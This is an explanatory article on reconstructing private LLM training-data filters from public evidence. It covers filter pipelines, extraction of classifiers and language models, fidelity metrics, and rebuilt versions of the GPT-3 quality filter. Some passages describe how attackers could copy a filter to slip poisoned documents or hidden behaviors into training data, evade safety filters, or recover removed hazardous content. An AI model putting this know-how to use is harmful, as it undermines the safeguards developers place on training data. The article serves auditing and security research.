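# Reconstructing a private training-data filter from released datasets and model behavior

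## What a training-data filter is and what outsiders can see of it

Language models learn mostly from web text, and their developers discard much of that text before training starts. The data filter is the set of rules and classifiers that determine which documents stay. It selects the kept set from the pool, which is usually a public web crawl. Filtering can produce a better model with the same amount of compute, and it can keep dangerous or illegal material out of the training data. Many developers publish a model but keep its filter private, so an outsider who wants to know what the filter removes has to build an imitation of it, called a surrogate, from public evidence.

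Public evidence about a filter can be very limited. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has one sentence about the safety filter. It says the company removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content from GPT-4o, an earlier model. A companion OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), repeats this and adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half. Readers have to go back to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* for a description of the filters themselves. It names the company's Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, and some "safety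 classifiers", and lists the kinds of content they target. The passage doesn't give a threshold, training examples or the share of documents removed.

### The pipeline

A filter usually has several steps. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, list those behind seven popular open datasets: text extraction, rule-based filtering, removal of duplicates, and filtering with a learned classifier. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a newer pipeline, calls the core design of existing pipelines largely homogeneous. An outsider can therefore guess the outline of a private filter without any disclosure. The details vary a good deal and are harder to guess.

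*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest public accounts of training-data filtering. The developers started from 104 dumps of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web, and counted what was left as they filtered.

| Step | What the developers removed | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | page code | 252.6 billion |
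| Rules and language identification | spam and adult sites, very short or long texts, heavy repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | copies that differ in a header or footer | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | recurring strings of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |
| Classifier and mixing | low-scoring text, surplus text on some topics | 3.15 billion |

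About one in eighty crawled documents reached the training mix. The filter removed about 96% of the documents before the quality classifier had any effect, so a surrogate that copies only the classifier accounts for a small part of the removals.

Early steps, such as extracting text from web pages, affect how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM, a public pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on which researchers can compare filters. They tested three ways of extracting the text. Models trained on text from the two programs that parsed the raw pages scored at least 2.5 points higher, averaged over 22 test tasks, than models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text.

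The last two steps in Olmo 3 are more elaborate than a cut-off. One classifier gave each document a quality score, and another assigned it to one of 24 topics. The developers split each topic into 20 quality tiers, which made 480 buckets. They set each topic's share by training many small models on different mixtures and fitting a regression to predict which mixture would do best. Within each topic, they repeated the best tiers and dropped the worst. In the example they plot, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. An ordinary threshold is the special case of this method in which every document appears once or not at all.

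The order of the steps also varies. Language identification can come before the rules, but the Olmo 3 developers ran it after most of them. They also applied their rules before removing duplicates, and they kept the most recent of the near copies. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA removed duplicates first and got better models by keeping the oldest copy. Two developers with the same pool and rules could therefore keep different versions of the same page.

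### Quality filters and safety filters

A quality filter selects text worth learning from. Its developers collect a reference set of the text they want and keep the documents that most resemble it, often a small share of those they score. Li and colleagues kept the top 10%. A safety filter uses examples or lists of unwanted text to remove what the model should not learn from, usually a small share of the data.

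*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a safety filter against hazardous biology. A blocklist of terms removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. When the researchers used a small language-model classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final phase, the share removed fell to 4.96%, because the classifier labelled nearly half of them harmless.

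Safety filters can target subjects other than weapons. OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic text in GPT-4's training data, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a filter for text about AI itself, whose keyword patterns flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers accepted many false positives so that the filter would miss little, and they consider the method too blunt for production.

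Quality filters may become less useful as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared several open filters with the raw pool and found that the raw pool gave better results at high levels of compute. That result does not carry over to safety filters, which are meant to keep a model from learning certain things. Safety filters matter most for open-weight models, because a user who holds the weights can often undo later safety training with little effort. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), counts stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for such models. In its tests on protein models, filtering was effective and selective but did not necessarily hold up against further training.

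### How a simple classifier works

The simplest learned filter gives each document x a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold t:

score(x) = σ(w · f(x) + b), and the filter keeps x if score(x) > t

Here f(x) is a list of counts, one for each word or short word sequence in the vocabulary. The list w holds a weight for each entry, positive for words typical of the reference set and negative for words typical of ordinary web text, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. In a safety filter, the score measures harm, and the filter removes any document that scores above the threshold.

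Because σ always increases with z, the test score(x) > t is equivalent to w · f(x) > ln(t/(1 − t)) − b. The threshold t and the constant b therefore affect the decision only through the single number on the right. An outsider who sees only which documents were kept cannot determine t and b separately, but can reproduce the filter's decisions without doing so.

The common lightweight version is fastText, a free tool for classifying text. It gives every word a vector, averages the vectors over the document and applies a linear classifier to the average. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced the method, adds word sequences as features to capture some word order. It sorts the sequences into a fixed number of bins, 10 million if they are pairs. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that the vectors need only as many dimensions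 as there are classes. With only two classes, keep and drop, each word affects the outcome only through the dot product of its vector with the difference between the two class vectors, which is a single number. A fastText filter therefore reduces to the formula above, with one weight per word or bin and with f(x) holding frequencies instead of raw counts.

This crude method works surprisingly well. When Li and colleagues trained models on the output of several filters, fastText scored 30.2 on average across 22 tasks. The best alternative scored 29.2, and a language model asked whether each document was helpful scored 28.6. The choice of reference set made a larger difference. In a comparison using larger models, a reference set of instruction-style text and explanatory Reddit posts scored 41.0, an approximation of the reference set behind GPT-3 scored 37.5, and a collection of web pages called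 OpenWebText2 scored 34.7. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the score by 2.3 points. For an outsider, identifying the reference set is therefore more useful than identifying the type of classifier, which is easy to guess.

Large language models can judge documents with more subtlety but are too expensive to run over billions of pages. A developer can instead have one label a sample and train a cheaper classifier on the labels, which makes the labeling prompt part of the filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several such options at Anthropic for CBRN content. They had no labeled documents to test on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of it without refusals to write harmless and harmful ones. On these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm achieved an F1 score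 of 0.96 (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94, and they used it to scan the whole training set. When they added the large model as a second check on the small one's output, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of CBRN weapons than one trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. An outsider's surrogate filter could likewise do well on synthetic documents and poorly on real pages.

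### What developers withhold, and why

A developer may withhold the classifier's weights, the threshold, the labels, the labeling prompt, the reference set or the order of the steps. Some disclose one part without the others. Chen and colleagues published their threshold, 0.939, but it is of little use without the classifier that produces the scores.

European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but it requires little detail about filters. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is intended only as a common minimal baseline. *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, by the compliance firm ISMS.online, explains that developers must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content but need not reveal trade secrets. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6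 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl as a source and describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". To deal with illegal content, OpenAI says it may use keyword rules, matching against known files and model-based classifiers. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin complained of unclear language across the 39 summaries it assessed.

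The most obvious reason for silence is competition, as the exemption for trade secrets suggests. Li and colleagues found that details of the filtering model alone could move a model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 35% to 44%. A developer may also fear that people will write documents to get past a published safety filter, and a blocklist of hazardous terms is a guide to hazardous topics. Developers may also worry about lawsuits. AIAL found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, although Reddit had sued the company over alleged scraping. Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything except a replaceable key is known, gives a reason to doubt that secrecy protects a safety filter.

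### What evidence an outsider may hold

The possible evidence runs from nearly complete to very weak. Here it is with the strongest kind first.

1. The classifier's weights. The outsider can simply run the classifier, as anyone can with the quality classifier that the Allen Institute released for *Olmo 3*. Only the threshold and the other steps remain to be found.
2. Scores for individual documents. With the formula above, ln(score/(1 − score)) equals w · f(x) + b, so every scored document yields one linear equation in the unknown weights.
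3. The kept set together with the pool. Each document in the pool becomes a training example with the label "kept" or "dropped". Li and colleagues released both for DCLM, and GneissWeb, a filtered web dataset from IBM, offers a similar opening. The labels are noisy, since a missing document may have fallen to a rule or been a duplicate.
4. The kept set alone. The outsider has examples of what the filter keeps and must guess at what it drops.
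5. A written description. This may be a recipe with a named reference set, or a phrase like the one in the summary for GPT-6 Astra.
6. A model trained on the kept set. The filter has left its mark only indirectly, through what the model can do and how it writes.

The amount of evidence matters as well as the kind. A careful description of the filter that names a public reference set could well be more useful than a small or outdated set of data that passed it.

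The documents a filter keeps carry traces of the pipeline, even without the rejected documents for comparison. Mansour and Heckel trained a small model to distinguish passages from C4 and FineWeb, two web datasets built from Common Crawl by similar steps. The model was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other formatting, the model's accuracy fell to 72%. Much of the trace was therefore in the text's layout, which can come from the extraction program rather than the developer's preference for certain documents.

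A filter's effect can be even harder to detect in a trained model. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing would score 25%. They could measure the drop because they had trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. Outsiders almost never have such a model. The effect of halving the biology data for gpt-oss was even less visible. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had similar biology scores to o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut. Outsiders have only the gpt-oss models and a few sentences about the filter, which are the two weakest kinds of evidence.

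### Who wants a reconstruction

Auditors of bias want to know whose writing a filter discards. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the reference set behind a quality classifier reflects the values of the developers who chose it. With a surrogate, an auditor can run text by different groups through an approximation of the filter and compare keep rates, the shares of text that get through. High average agreement with the real filter is not enough for this purpose, because a surrogate that errs mostly on a minority dialect can agree on nearly every document and still give a misleading keep rate for that dialect.

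Builders of open datasets only need a filtered set that trains an equally good model, even if it contains different documents. Li and colleagues took this approach when they reproduced the filtering of RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, and approximated GPT-3's reference set from public sources.

Some attackers want to get their own documents into the training set, perhaps to plant false information or a hidden behavior in the model. Their surrogate filter can be wrong about most of the web as long as it is right about the few documents they plan to publish. Others may want to know what a safety filter removed from an open-weight model's training data so that they can train the model on it.

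## What model extraction research shows, and how to measure a copy

An attacker who wants one document accepted needs a different copy of a filter than an auditor who wants keep rates for many groups of writers. Research on model extraction, which means copying a model from its answers without access to its weights, offers ways to tell such copies apart. The field began with classifiers much like data filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how a spammer could reverse engineer a simple spam filter by sending it messages and observing which ones it blocked. Later researchers moved on to commercial prediction services and then to large language models.

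### Three goals

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals. O(x) is the original model's decision on an input x, and C(x) is the copy's.

- Functional equivalence: C(x) = O(x) for every possible input.
- Fidelity: C(x) = O(x) as often as possible on inputs from a stated source, such as ordinary web pages.
- Task accuracy: C(x) is correct as often as possible, whatever O(x) is.

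A copy's fidelity to the original can conflict with its accuracy, because matching the original means repeating its mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues set aside the stricter goal of recovering the exact weights, because many different sets of weights produce identical behavior. For example, adding the same amount to the constant in a simple filter's score and to its threshold leaves every decision unchanged.

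A bias audit needs a surrogate with high fidelity to the private filter, measured separately for each group whose writing the auditor cares about. A surrogate that treated a dialect more fairly than the private filter does would be a better filter, but it would be useless for the audit because it would not reproduce the private filter's bias.

Someone who wants to replicate a dataset needs a surrogate filter that does the task as well as the original. There is no correct answer to whether a given web page belongs in a training set, so the way to test the surrogate is to train a model on the pages it keeps and measure how well that model performs.

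A security assessment needs fidelity on the documents an attacker might write, which can be very unlike the average web page. Lowd and Meek define the attacker's problem even more narrowly, as finding a message that passes the filter and is still close to the one the spammer wanted to send, without trying to model the whole filter. Functional equivalence would give perfect fidelity on every kind of text, but it can be hard to confirm. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

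### Agreement when the filter drops most documents

Researchers usually report fidelity as the share of decisions on which the copy and the original agree. This share is misleadingly high for a filter that drops most of its pool. Suppose a private filter and a surrogate each keep 10% of 1,000,000 documents, and 70% of the documents the surrogate keeps are ones the filter also keeps. They agree on 94% of decisions, even though the surrogate misses 30% of the documents the filter keeps.

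| | Private filter keeps | Private filter drops |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate keeps | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Surrogate drops | 30,000 | 870,000 |

The two agree on 940,000 documents, or 94%. Most of these are documents that both drop. A surrogate that drops everything would agree with the filter on 90%.

Two other measures are more informative. Overlap over union divides the documents that both keep by the documents that at least one of them keeps: 70,000/130,000, or 0.54. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If the surrogate had picked its 10% at random, the two would both keep 1% of the documents and both drop 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the surrogate covers:

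kappa = (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.67

| Surrogate | Agreement | Overlap over union | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps a random 10% | 82% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Keeps 10%, shares 70% of them | 94% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Keeps 10%, shares 95% of them | 99% | 0.90 | 0.94 |

When the filter and the surrogate each keep a share k of the pool and have a fraction s of their choices in common, agreement is 1 − 2k(1 − s) and kappa is (s − k)/(1 − k). For a fixed s, agreement rises as k gets smaller, so agreement figures for filters with different keep rates are not comparable. The same formula applies to removals. If a safety filter and its surrogate each remove 5% of documents and have 70% of those removals in common, their agreement is 97%.

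A wrong threshold can also make a good surrogate look bad. A surrogate that ranks every document exactly as the private filter does, but keeps the top 20% instead of the top 10%, has 90% agreement and an overlap over union of 0.50. Both scores are lower than those of the surrogate above, even though correcting the threshold would make this one match the filter exactly. An evaluator should match the keep rates before comparing two surrogates.

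Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. Among 1,000 documents drawn at random, the private filter keeps only about 100, so an estimate that the surrogate finds 70% of them has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Sampling kept documents at a higher rate, and weighting the results to correct for it, gives a more precise estimate for the same effort.

### Ordinary and unusual text

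Even a well-chosen measure describes only the inputs it was computed on. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier on the original's training images and its answers to them. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to mislead the original, and 60.2% of images made of random pixels. Using the same random starting weights and order of training examples raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%. Agreement was easiest to reach on the most typical images of each class.

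A copy can also match the original better on random inputs than on real data. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied a decision tree that detects spam. One version of their copy matched the original on all the randomly generated inputs they tried, but on only 87.2% of the real data.

Average agreement can hide errors on rare kinds of text, such as a minority dialect. An auditor therefore needs labeled examples from each group of interest, and a security reviewer needs examples that resemble an attacker's documents.

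### Why scores leak more than decisions

How closely a copy can match the original depends heavily on what the original returns. Tramèr and colleagues studied logistic regression, which has the same formula as the simple filter, so each score again gives one linear equation: ln(score/(1 − score)) = w · f(x) + b. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 scored inputs are enough to find them if the equations are independent.

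Take d = 2, for a toy filter that counts only the words "theorem" and "casino". An outsider sees the scores of three documents.

| Document | Count of "theorem" | Count of "casino" | Score | ln(score/(1 − score)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.953 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 |

Document A gives b = −1. Document B gives 2w₁ + b = 3, so w₁ = 2. Document C gives w₁ + w₂ + b = −2, so w₂ = −3. The outsider can now score any document. One with three uses of "theorem" and one of "casino" has a weighted sum of 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a score of 0.881. If document C had contained "theorem" four times and "casino" not at all, w₂ would still be unknown. The outsider has to infer the threshold from keep-or-drop decisions, which place it between the highest score of a dropped document and the lowest score of a kept one.

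In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with two-class models, this method needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The copies made the same decision as the original on every input tested, and their scores differed by less than one part in a billion. The method also worked on models that the researchers had trained through Amazon's online prediction service. Amazon's documentation left out some of the steps that turned raw inputs into features, so the researchers guessed them, tried an extraction and checked whether the result fitted. An outsider who knows the type of a filter but not how it prepares its text could do the same.

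fastText seems harder to copy because it stores a whole vector for each word. Yet with two classes it reduces to one effective weight per word or bin, as the algebra in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* showed. If the vectors have 100 entries and the vocabulary has a million words, the file holds 100 million word-vector entries, but a copy needs only a million weights. There is not even a separate constant to find, because word frequencies add up to one and adding the same amount to every weight has the effect of a constant. So d independent scored documents are enough, instead of d + 1.

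For a fastText filter with 10 million bins, d is still very large. An outsider with fewer than d scored documents can solve only for some combinations of weights, and learns nothing about words absent from those documents. Rounding also loses information, especially for scores near 0 or 1. A score of 0.99 corresponds to 4.6 in the linear equation and 0.995 to 5.3, so a service that reports two decimals obscures this difference.

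A commercial email filter, Proofpoint Email Protection, leaked its scores this way by writing them into email headers, according to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copycat classifier, study it, and use what they learned to write emails that the real filter would score more favorably. The entry links to code and conference slides by the researchers who did this, and to an advisory from Proofpoint. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the catalog of such flaws, lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality. That rating covers only the leak, and the damage from a malicious email that gets through could be much greater.

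Proofpoint's product and a training-data filter both classify text written by strangers, some of whom want to evade the classifier. A developer who released a dataset with the private filter's score attached to each document would repeat Proofpoint's leak on a much larger scale.

Explanations can reveal even more than scores. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use them. For a linear model, one explanation of how a small change in each input feature would affect the output reveals every weight. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the usual label "black box" is too broad to describe a system's exposure, because it covers both services that return only a decision and services that return detailed explanations. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, extracted decision trees with perfect fidelity from a service that returns, for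 each input, the nearest input with a different outcome.

### Learning from decisions alone

Hiding the scores makes extraction slower. Lowd and Meek's method for linear filters starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through. It changes the features of the first message, one at a time, to match the second until the decision flips. This reveals a feature that affects the decision and whether its weight is positive or negative. The method then adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly at the threshold. From there, it measures how far each other feature must move to flip the decision, which gives that feature's weight relative to the one already found. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

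This works when features can take any value. The problem is much harder when each feature only records whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word ever affects the decision is then NP-complete. But they also proved that a spammer could find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again using a polynomial number of queries. The difficulty of fully copying a filter is therefore not evidence that it's secure, since it may still be fairly easy to evade.

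Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs when the scores are hidden. Without scores, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times the 41 that extracting the same models had taken with scores. A less exact method worked better when queries were limited. It trained a copy, queried the original on the inputs where the copy was least certain, and trained again. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99% of inputs.

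In both methods, the learner chooses its queries. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, also measured how closely a learner can copy a model from its decisions on randomly chosen inputs. The originals were logistic regressions for seven two-class tasks on census records, images and short texts. For each task, Gaikwad trained copies on increasing numbers of labels, L, and fitted a curve in which the error (the share of decisions on which the copy and the original differ) is proportional to L^(−ρ). Theory suggests a ρ of about 0.5, which would make the error inversely proportional to the square root of L. The fitted ρ was between 0.32 and 0.80 on six of the datasets and 1.12 on the seventh.

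To cut the error from 10% to 1%, the learner must multiply the number of labels by 10^(1/ρ). Small differences in the exponent change this factor greatly.

| Task | Exponent ρ | Labels needed to go from 10% to 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of clothing in photographs | 0.32 | about 1,300 times as many |
| Theoretical expectation | 0.5 | 100 times |
| Toxic online comments | 0.60 | about 46 times |
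| Income in census records | 0.80 | about 18 times |
| Types of question | 1.12 | about 8 times |

On the census task, the measured error was 9.5% with 200 labels, 2.4% with 1,000 and 0.5% with 5,000. A published method that chooses its queries had a 0.6% error with 1,000 labels.

For a filter that keeps 10% of its pool, reducing a surrogate's error from 10% to 1% matters more than the raw percentages suggest. A surrogate with 10% error can be useless, since rejecting every document gives the same error. With 1% error, a surrogate that keeps the same share of documents as the filter keeps 95% of the documents the filter keeps. At the expected rate of improvement, a hundredfold increase in labels could therefore turn a copy that is useless to an auditor into one good enough for many purposes.

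Gaikwad's rates are probably optimistic for real filters. The copies had the same form as the originals and used the same features, and every label was correct. A surrogate that lacks a feature the private filter relies on will keep making some errors, however many labels it gets. The originals were also small, with between 68 and 784 features, while a fastText filter can have millions of weights. In Gaikwad's worst-case analysis, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the classifier's complexity. But unlabeled data can make up for some missing labels. When Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier, 250 labels plus a large set of unlabeled pictures gave better fidelity than 4,000 labels alone. An outsider copying a data filter often has a huge supply of unlabeled text, because the pool is usually public.

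### Larger models

Data filters can also be neural networks, for which exact copying has progressed more slowly. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of small networks with one hidden layer. These networks used a common type of unit that outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold. The researchers found the inputs at which a unit switches on and used them to work out the weights leading into it. They needed raw outputs with very high precision.

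Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first attack that in theory achieves functional equivalence from a model's decisions alone. It took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. Deep networks remain an obstacle because some of their units are almost always on. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that even one such unit can block the attack, because the chance of seeing it switch shrinks exponentially with depth. The method in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) is faster by several orders of magnitude, but it was still tested only on small networks.

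Researchers have extracted either an exact part of a production language model or an approximate copy of its behavior. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. This layer is a matrix that turns an internal list of h numbers into one value for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, but the lists of output values have only h independent directions because each is computed from h numbers. Carlini and colleagues collected more than h of these lists and counted the independent directions to find h. The same calculation gave them the matrix, up to a linear transformation. They relied on two features of the public interface, one that showed probabilities and one that let users adjust them. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to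 make the attack harder.

Approximate copying needs only the text of a model's answers. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that three competing laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and copy their abilities. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of copying a model from its answers under the same conditions. They found that the ranking depended on whether they measured the copy's abilities or its fidelity to the original, so the distinction between these goals matters for large models as well as for spam filters.

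A simple linear filter is far easier to copy than any of these networks, and an outsider with enough scores could copy it exactly. If the filter is built on a language model, an outsider could probably make only an approximate copy, and its errors on unusual text would be hard to predict.

### A training filter usually takes no queries

Almost all of these attacks depend on query access, the ability to submit inputs of one's own choice and see the answers. A training-data filter usually doesn't offer this, because it runs inside the developer's pipeline on documents the developer has collected, and the people who wrote them aren't told what it decided. At best, when a developer releases the kept set, an outsider can see which documents already on the web got through. The release usually doesn't include scores, and by then the decisions may be months old and the developer may be using a different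 filter.

This rules out the most efficient methods, because solving equations requires scores and Lowd and Meek's method chooses each query based on the previous answer. Locating a threshold along one feature to within one part in a thousand takes about ten answers in a row. An outsider who published test pages and waited to see which ones appeared in a dataset would need a new release for each answer, or about ten releases. Publishing a thousand variants at once would be quicker, but the developer would probably remove most of them as near duplicates, regardless of their scores.

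Gaikwad's experiment with random inputs is the closest match to this situation, because the learner neither chooses the inputs nor sees scores. An outsider who has the released documents that a filter kept may make up for the slower learning with more examples, since a web crawl holds billions of documents and Gaikwad's learners had at most a few thousand labels. Many developers release no filtered data, so an outsider has none of their filters' decisions to learn from.

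A private filter may have parts that the public can query. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4o used the company's Moderation API, to which outside developers can submit their own text. A reviewer should therefore check whether each component of a filter also runs in a product, what that product returns, and how many queries one account can make.

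## Rebuilding a filter from its published description

An outsider who can't query a filter can still build a surrogate if the developer has explained how the filter works. The best-studied case is the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI kept the classifier and the filtered data private, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described the method in a short appendix. Several groups have since tried to rebuild the filter from that description.

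### What OpenAI disclosed

GPT-3's web text came from monthly Common Crawl releases covering 2016 to 2019. Filtering reduced it from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3%. The filter used a logistic regression classifier on hashed word counts, built with standard tools from Spark, an open-source program for processing large datasets. Its positive examples included Wikipedia, books from the web, and WebText, OpenAI's private collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Its negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages.

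Instead of a fixed threshold, OpenAI used a random one. For each document, a program drew a random number X from a Pareto distribution with parameter α = 9 and kept the document if X > 1 − score. Brown and colleagues gave this rule as a line of code that calls NumPy, a common numerical library. NumPy's version of the distribution starts at 0, and the chance that X exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−α). A document with score s therefore has this chance of getting through:

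P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9)

| Score | Chance that the filter keeps the document |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The line of code is more useful to an outsider than a description in words would have been. In the textbook version of the Pareto distribution, X is never below 1, so using that version would keep practically every document.

OpenAI made its filter random so that it would keep mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike the reference set. As a result, two runs of the same filter keep different sets of documents. The chance that two independent runs both keep a document is (2 − s)^(−2α), the same as the chance that one run keeps it with α doubled. *The Pile* (2021), a paper on an open training dataset whose developers adopted OpenAI's rule, lists keep rates for several values of α. The rate is 23.9% at α = 3, the value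 they chose, and 9.7% at α = 6. A second run of their filter would therefore keep only about 41% of the documents that the first run kept (9.7/23.9), even with an identical classifier.

A surrogate cannot reproduce every decision of the GPT-3 filter without OpenAI's random draws, but it can reproduce the scores and therefore each document's chance of being kept. That is enough for an auditor who compares keep rates over thousands of documents, because the randomness averages out.

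### Four versions of one filter

The appendix omits the number of training examples, the number of bins for the hashed words, and the full list of reference texts. People rebuilding the filter also had to replace the private texts with public ones.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, took 80 million words of positive examples from each of three sources: Wikipedia, OpenWebText (an open imitation of WebText) and Books3 (a collection of copyrighted e-books). For negative examples, they took 240 million words from the September 2019 Common Crawl release. They split and hashed words as OpenAI had, and tried 100 random combinations of the remaining settings. The classifier had an F1 score of 90.4% on held-out text.

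*Data-Juicer* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Alibaba's data-processing software, describes a classifier built with the same Spark tools OpenAI used and a similar mix of Wikipedia, books and web pages. The classifier had an F1 score of 97.5%.

*The Pile* used a narrower reference set. OpenAI's appendix supports either choice, since it first describes WebText as the stand-in for high-quality text and later adds Wikipedia and books. *The Pile* tried its whole dataset as the reference set before settling on OpenWebText2, another imitation of WebText, and replaced logistic regression with fastText. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) used the same type of classifier and the same reference set, on the grounds that OpenAI had published none of its data or models.

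| Filter | Reference set | Classifier | F1 on its own test | Keep rate at α = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | WebText, Wikipedia, web books | logistic regression | not published | about 1.3%, judging by file sizes |
| Gururangan and colleagues | OpenWebText, Wikipedia, Books3 | logistic regression | 90.4% | not reported |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | OpenWebText2, Wikipedia, books | logistic regression | 97.5% | "basically aligned" with the original |
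| *The Pile* | OpenWebText2 | fastText | not reported | 6.0% |

### What the checks measure

The F1 scores measure how well each rebuilt classifier separates its own reference text from its own sample of the crawl, not how closely it agrees with OpenAI's filter. Measuring agreement would require OpenAI's decisions on some documents, which nobody outside the company could observe. The classifier that scored 97.5% may therefore be no closer to OpenAI's filter than the one that scored 90.4%.

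An F1 score of this kind depends heavily on how different the two classes are. When Chen, Huang and colleagues applied a similar method to computer code, with popular projects as the reference set, the score fell to 61.6%. They suspected that popularity was a poor way to divide the examples. A very high score isn't necessarily good for a filter, because the test counts crawled pages that look like reference text as errors, and those are the pages the filter is supposed to find.

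Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared their filter's keep rate with OpenAI's, a check that at least involves the original filter. They estimated OpenAI's rate from the amounts of data before and after filtering, and theirs was close. But a program that picked 1.3% of the documents at random would also match the rate, and its overlap over union with OpenAI's choices would be only about 0.006. The estimate is also rough, because the amount left after filtering may also reflect the removal of duplicates, which shrank OpenAI's datasets by about 10% on average.

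A mismatch in keep rates can be more informative. At α = 9, the filter in *The Pile* kept almost five times the share that OpenAI's did, so either its classifier gave higher scores or its developers started from cleaner text. OpenAI chose α to match the scores its classifier gave to WebText, so a surrogate that needs a very different α to match its own reference set probably scores documents differently from the original.

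### Whose writing the filter favors

Gururangan and colleagues built their surrogate for an audit. They collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, scored them, and compared the scores with data on each school and its surroundings.

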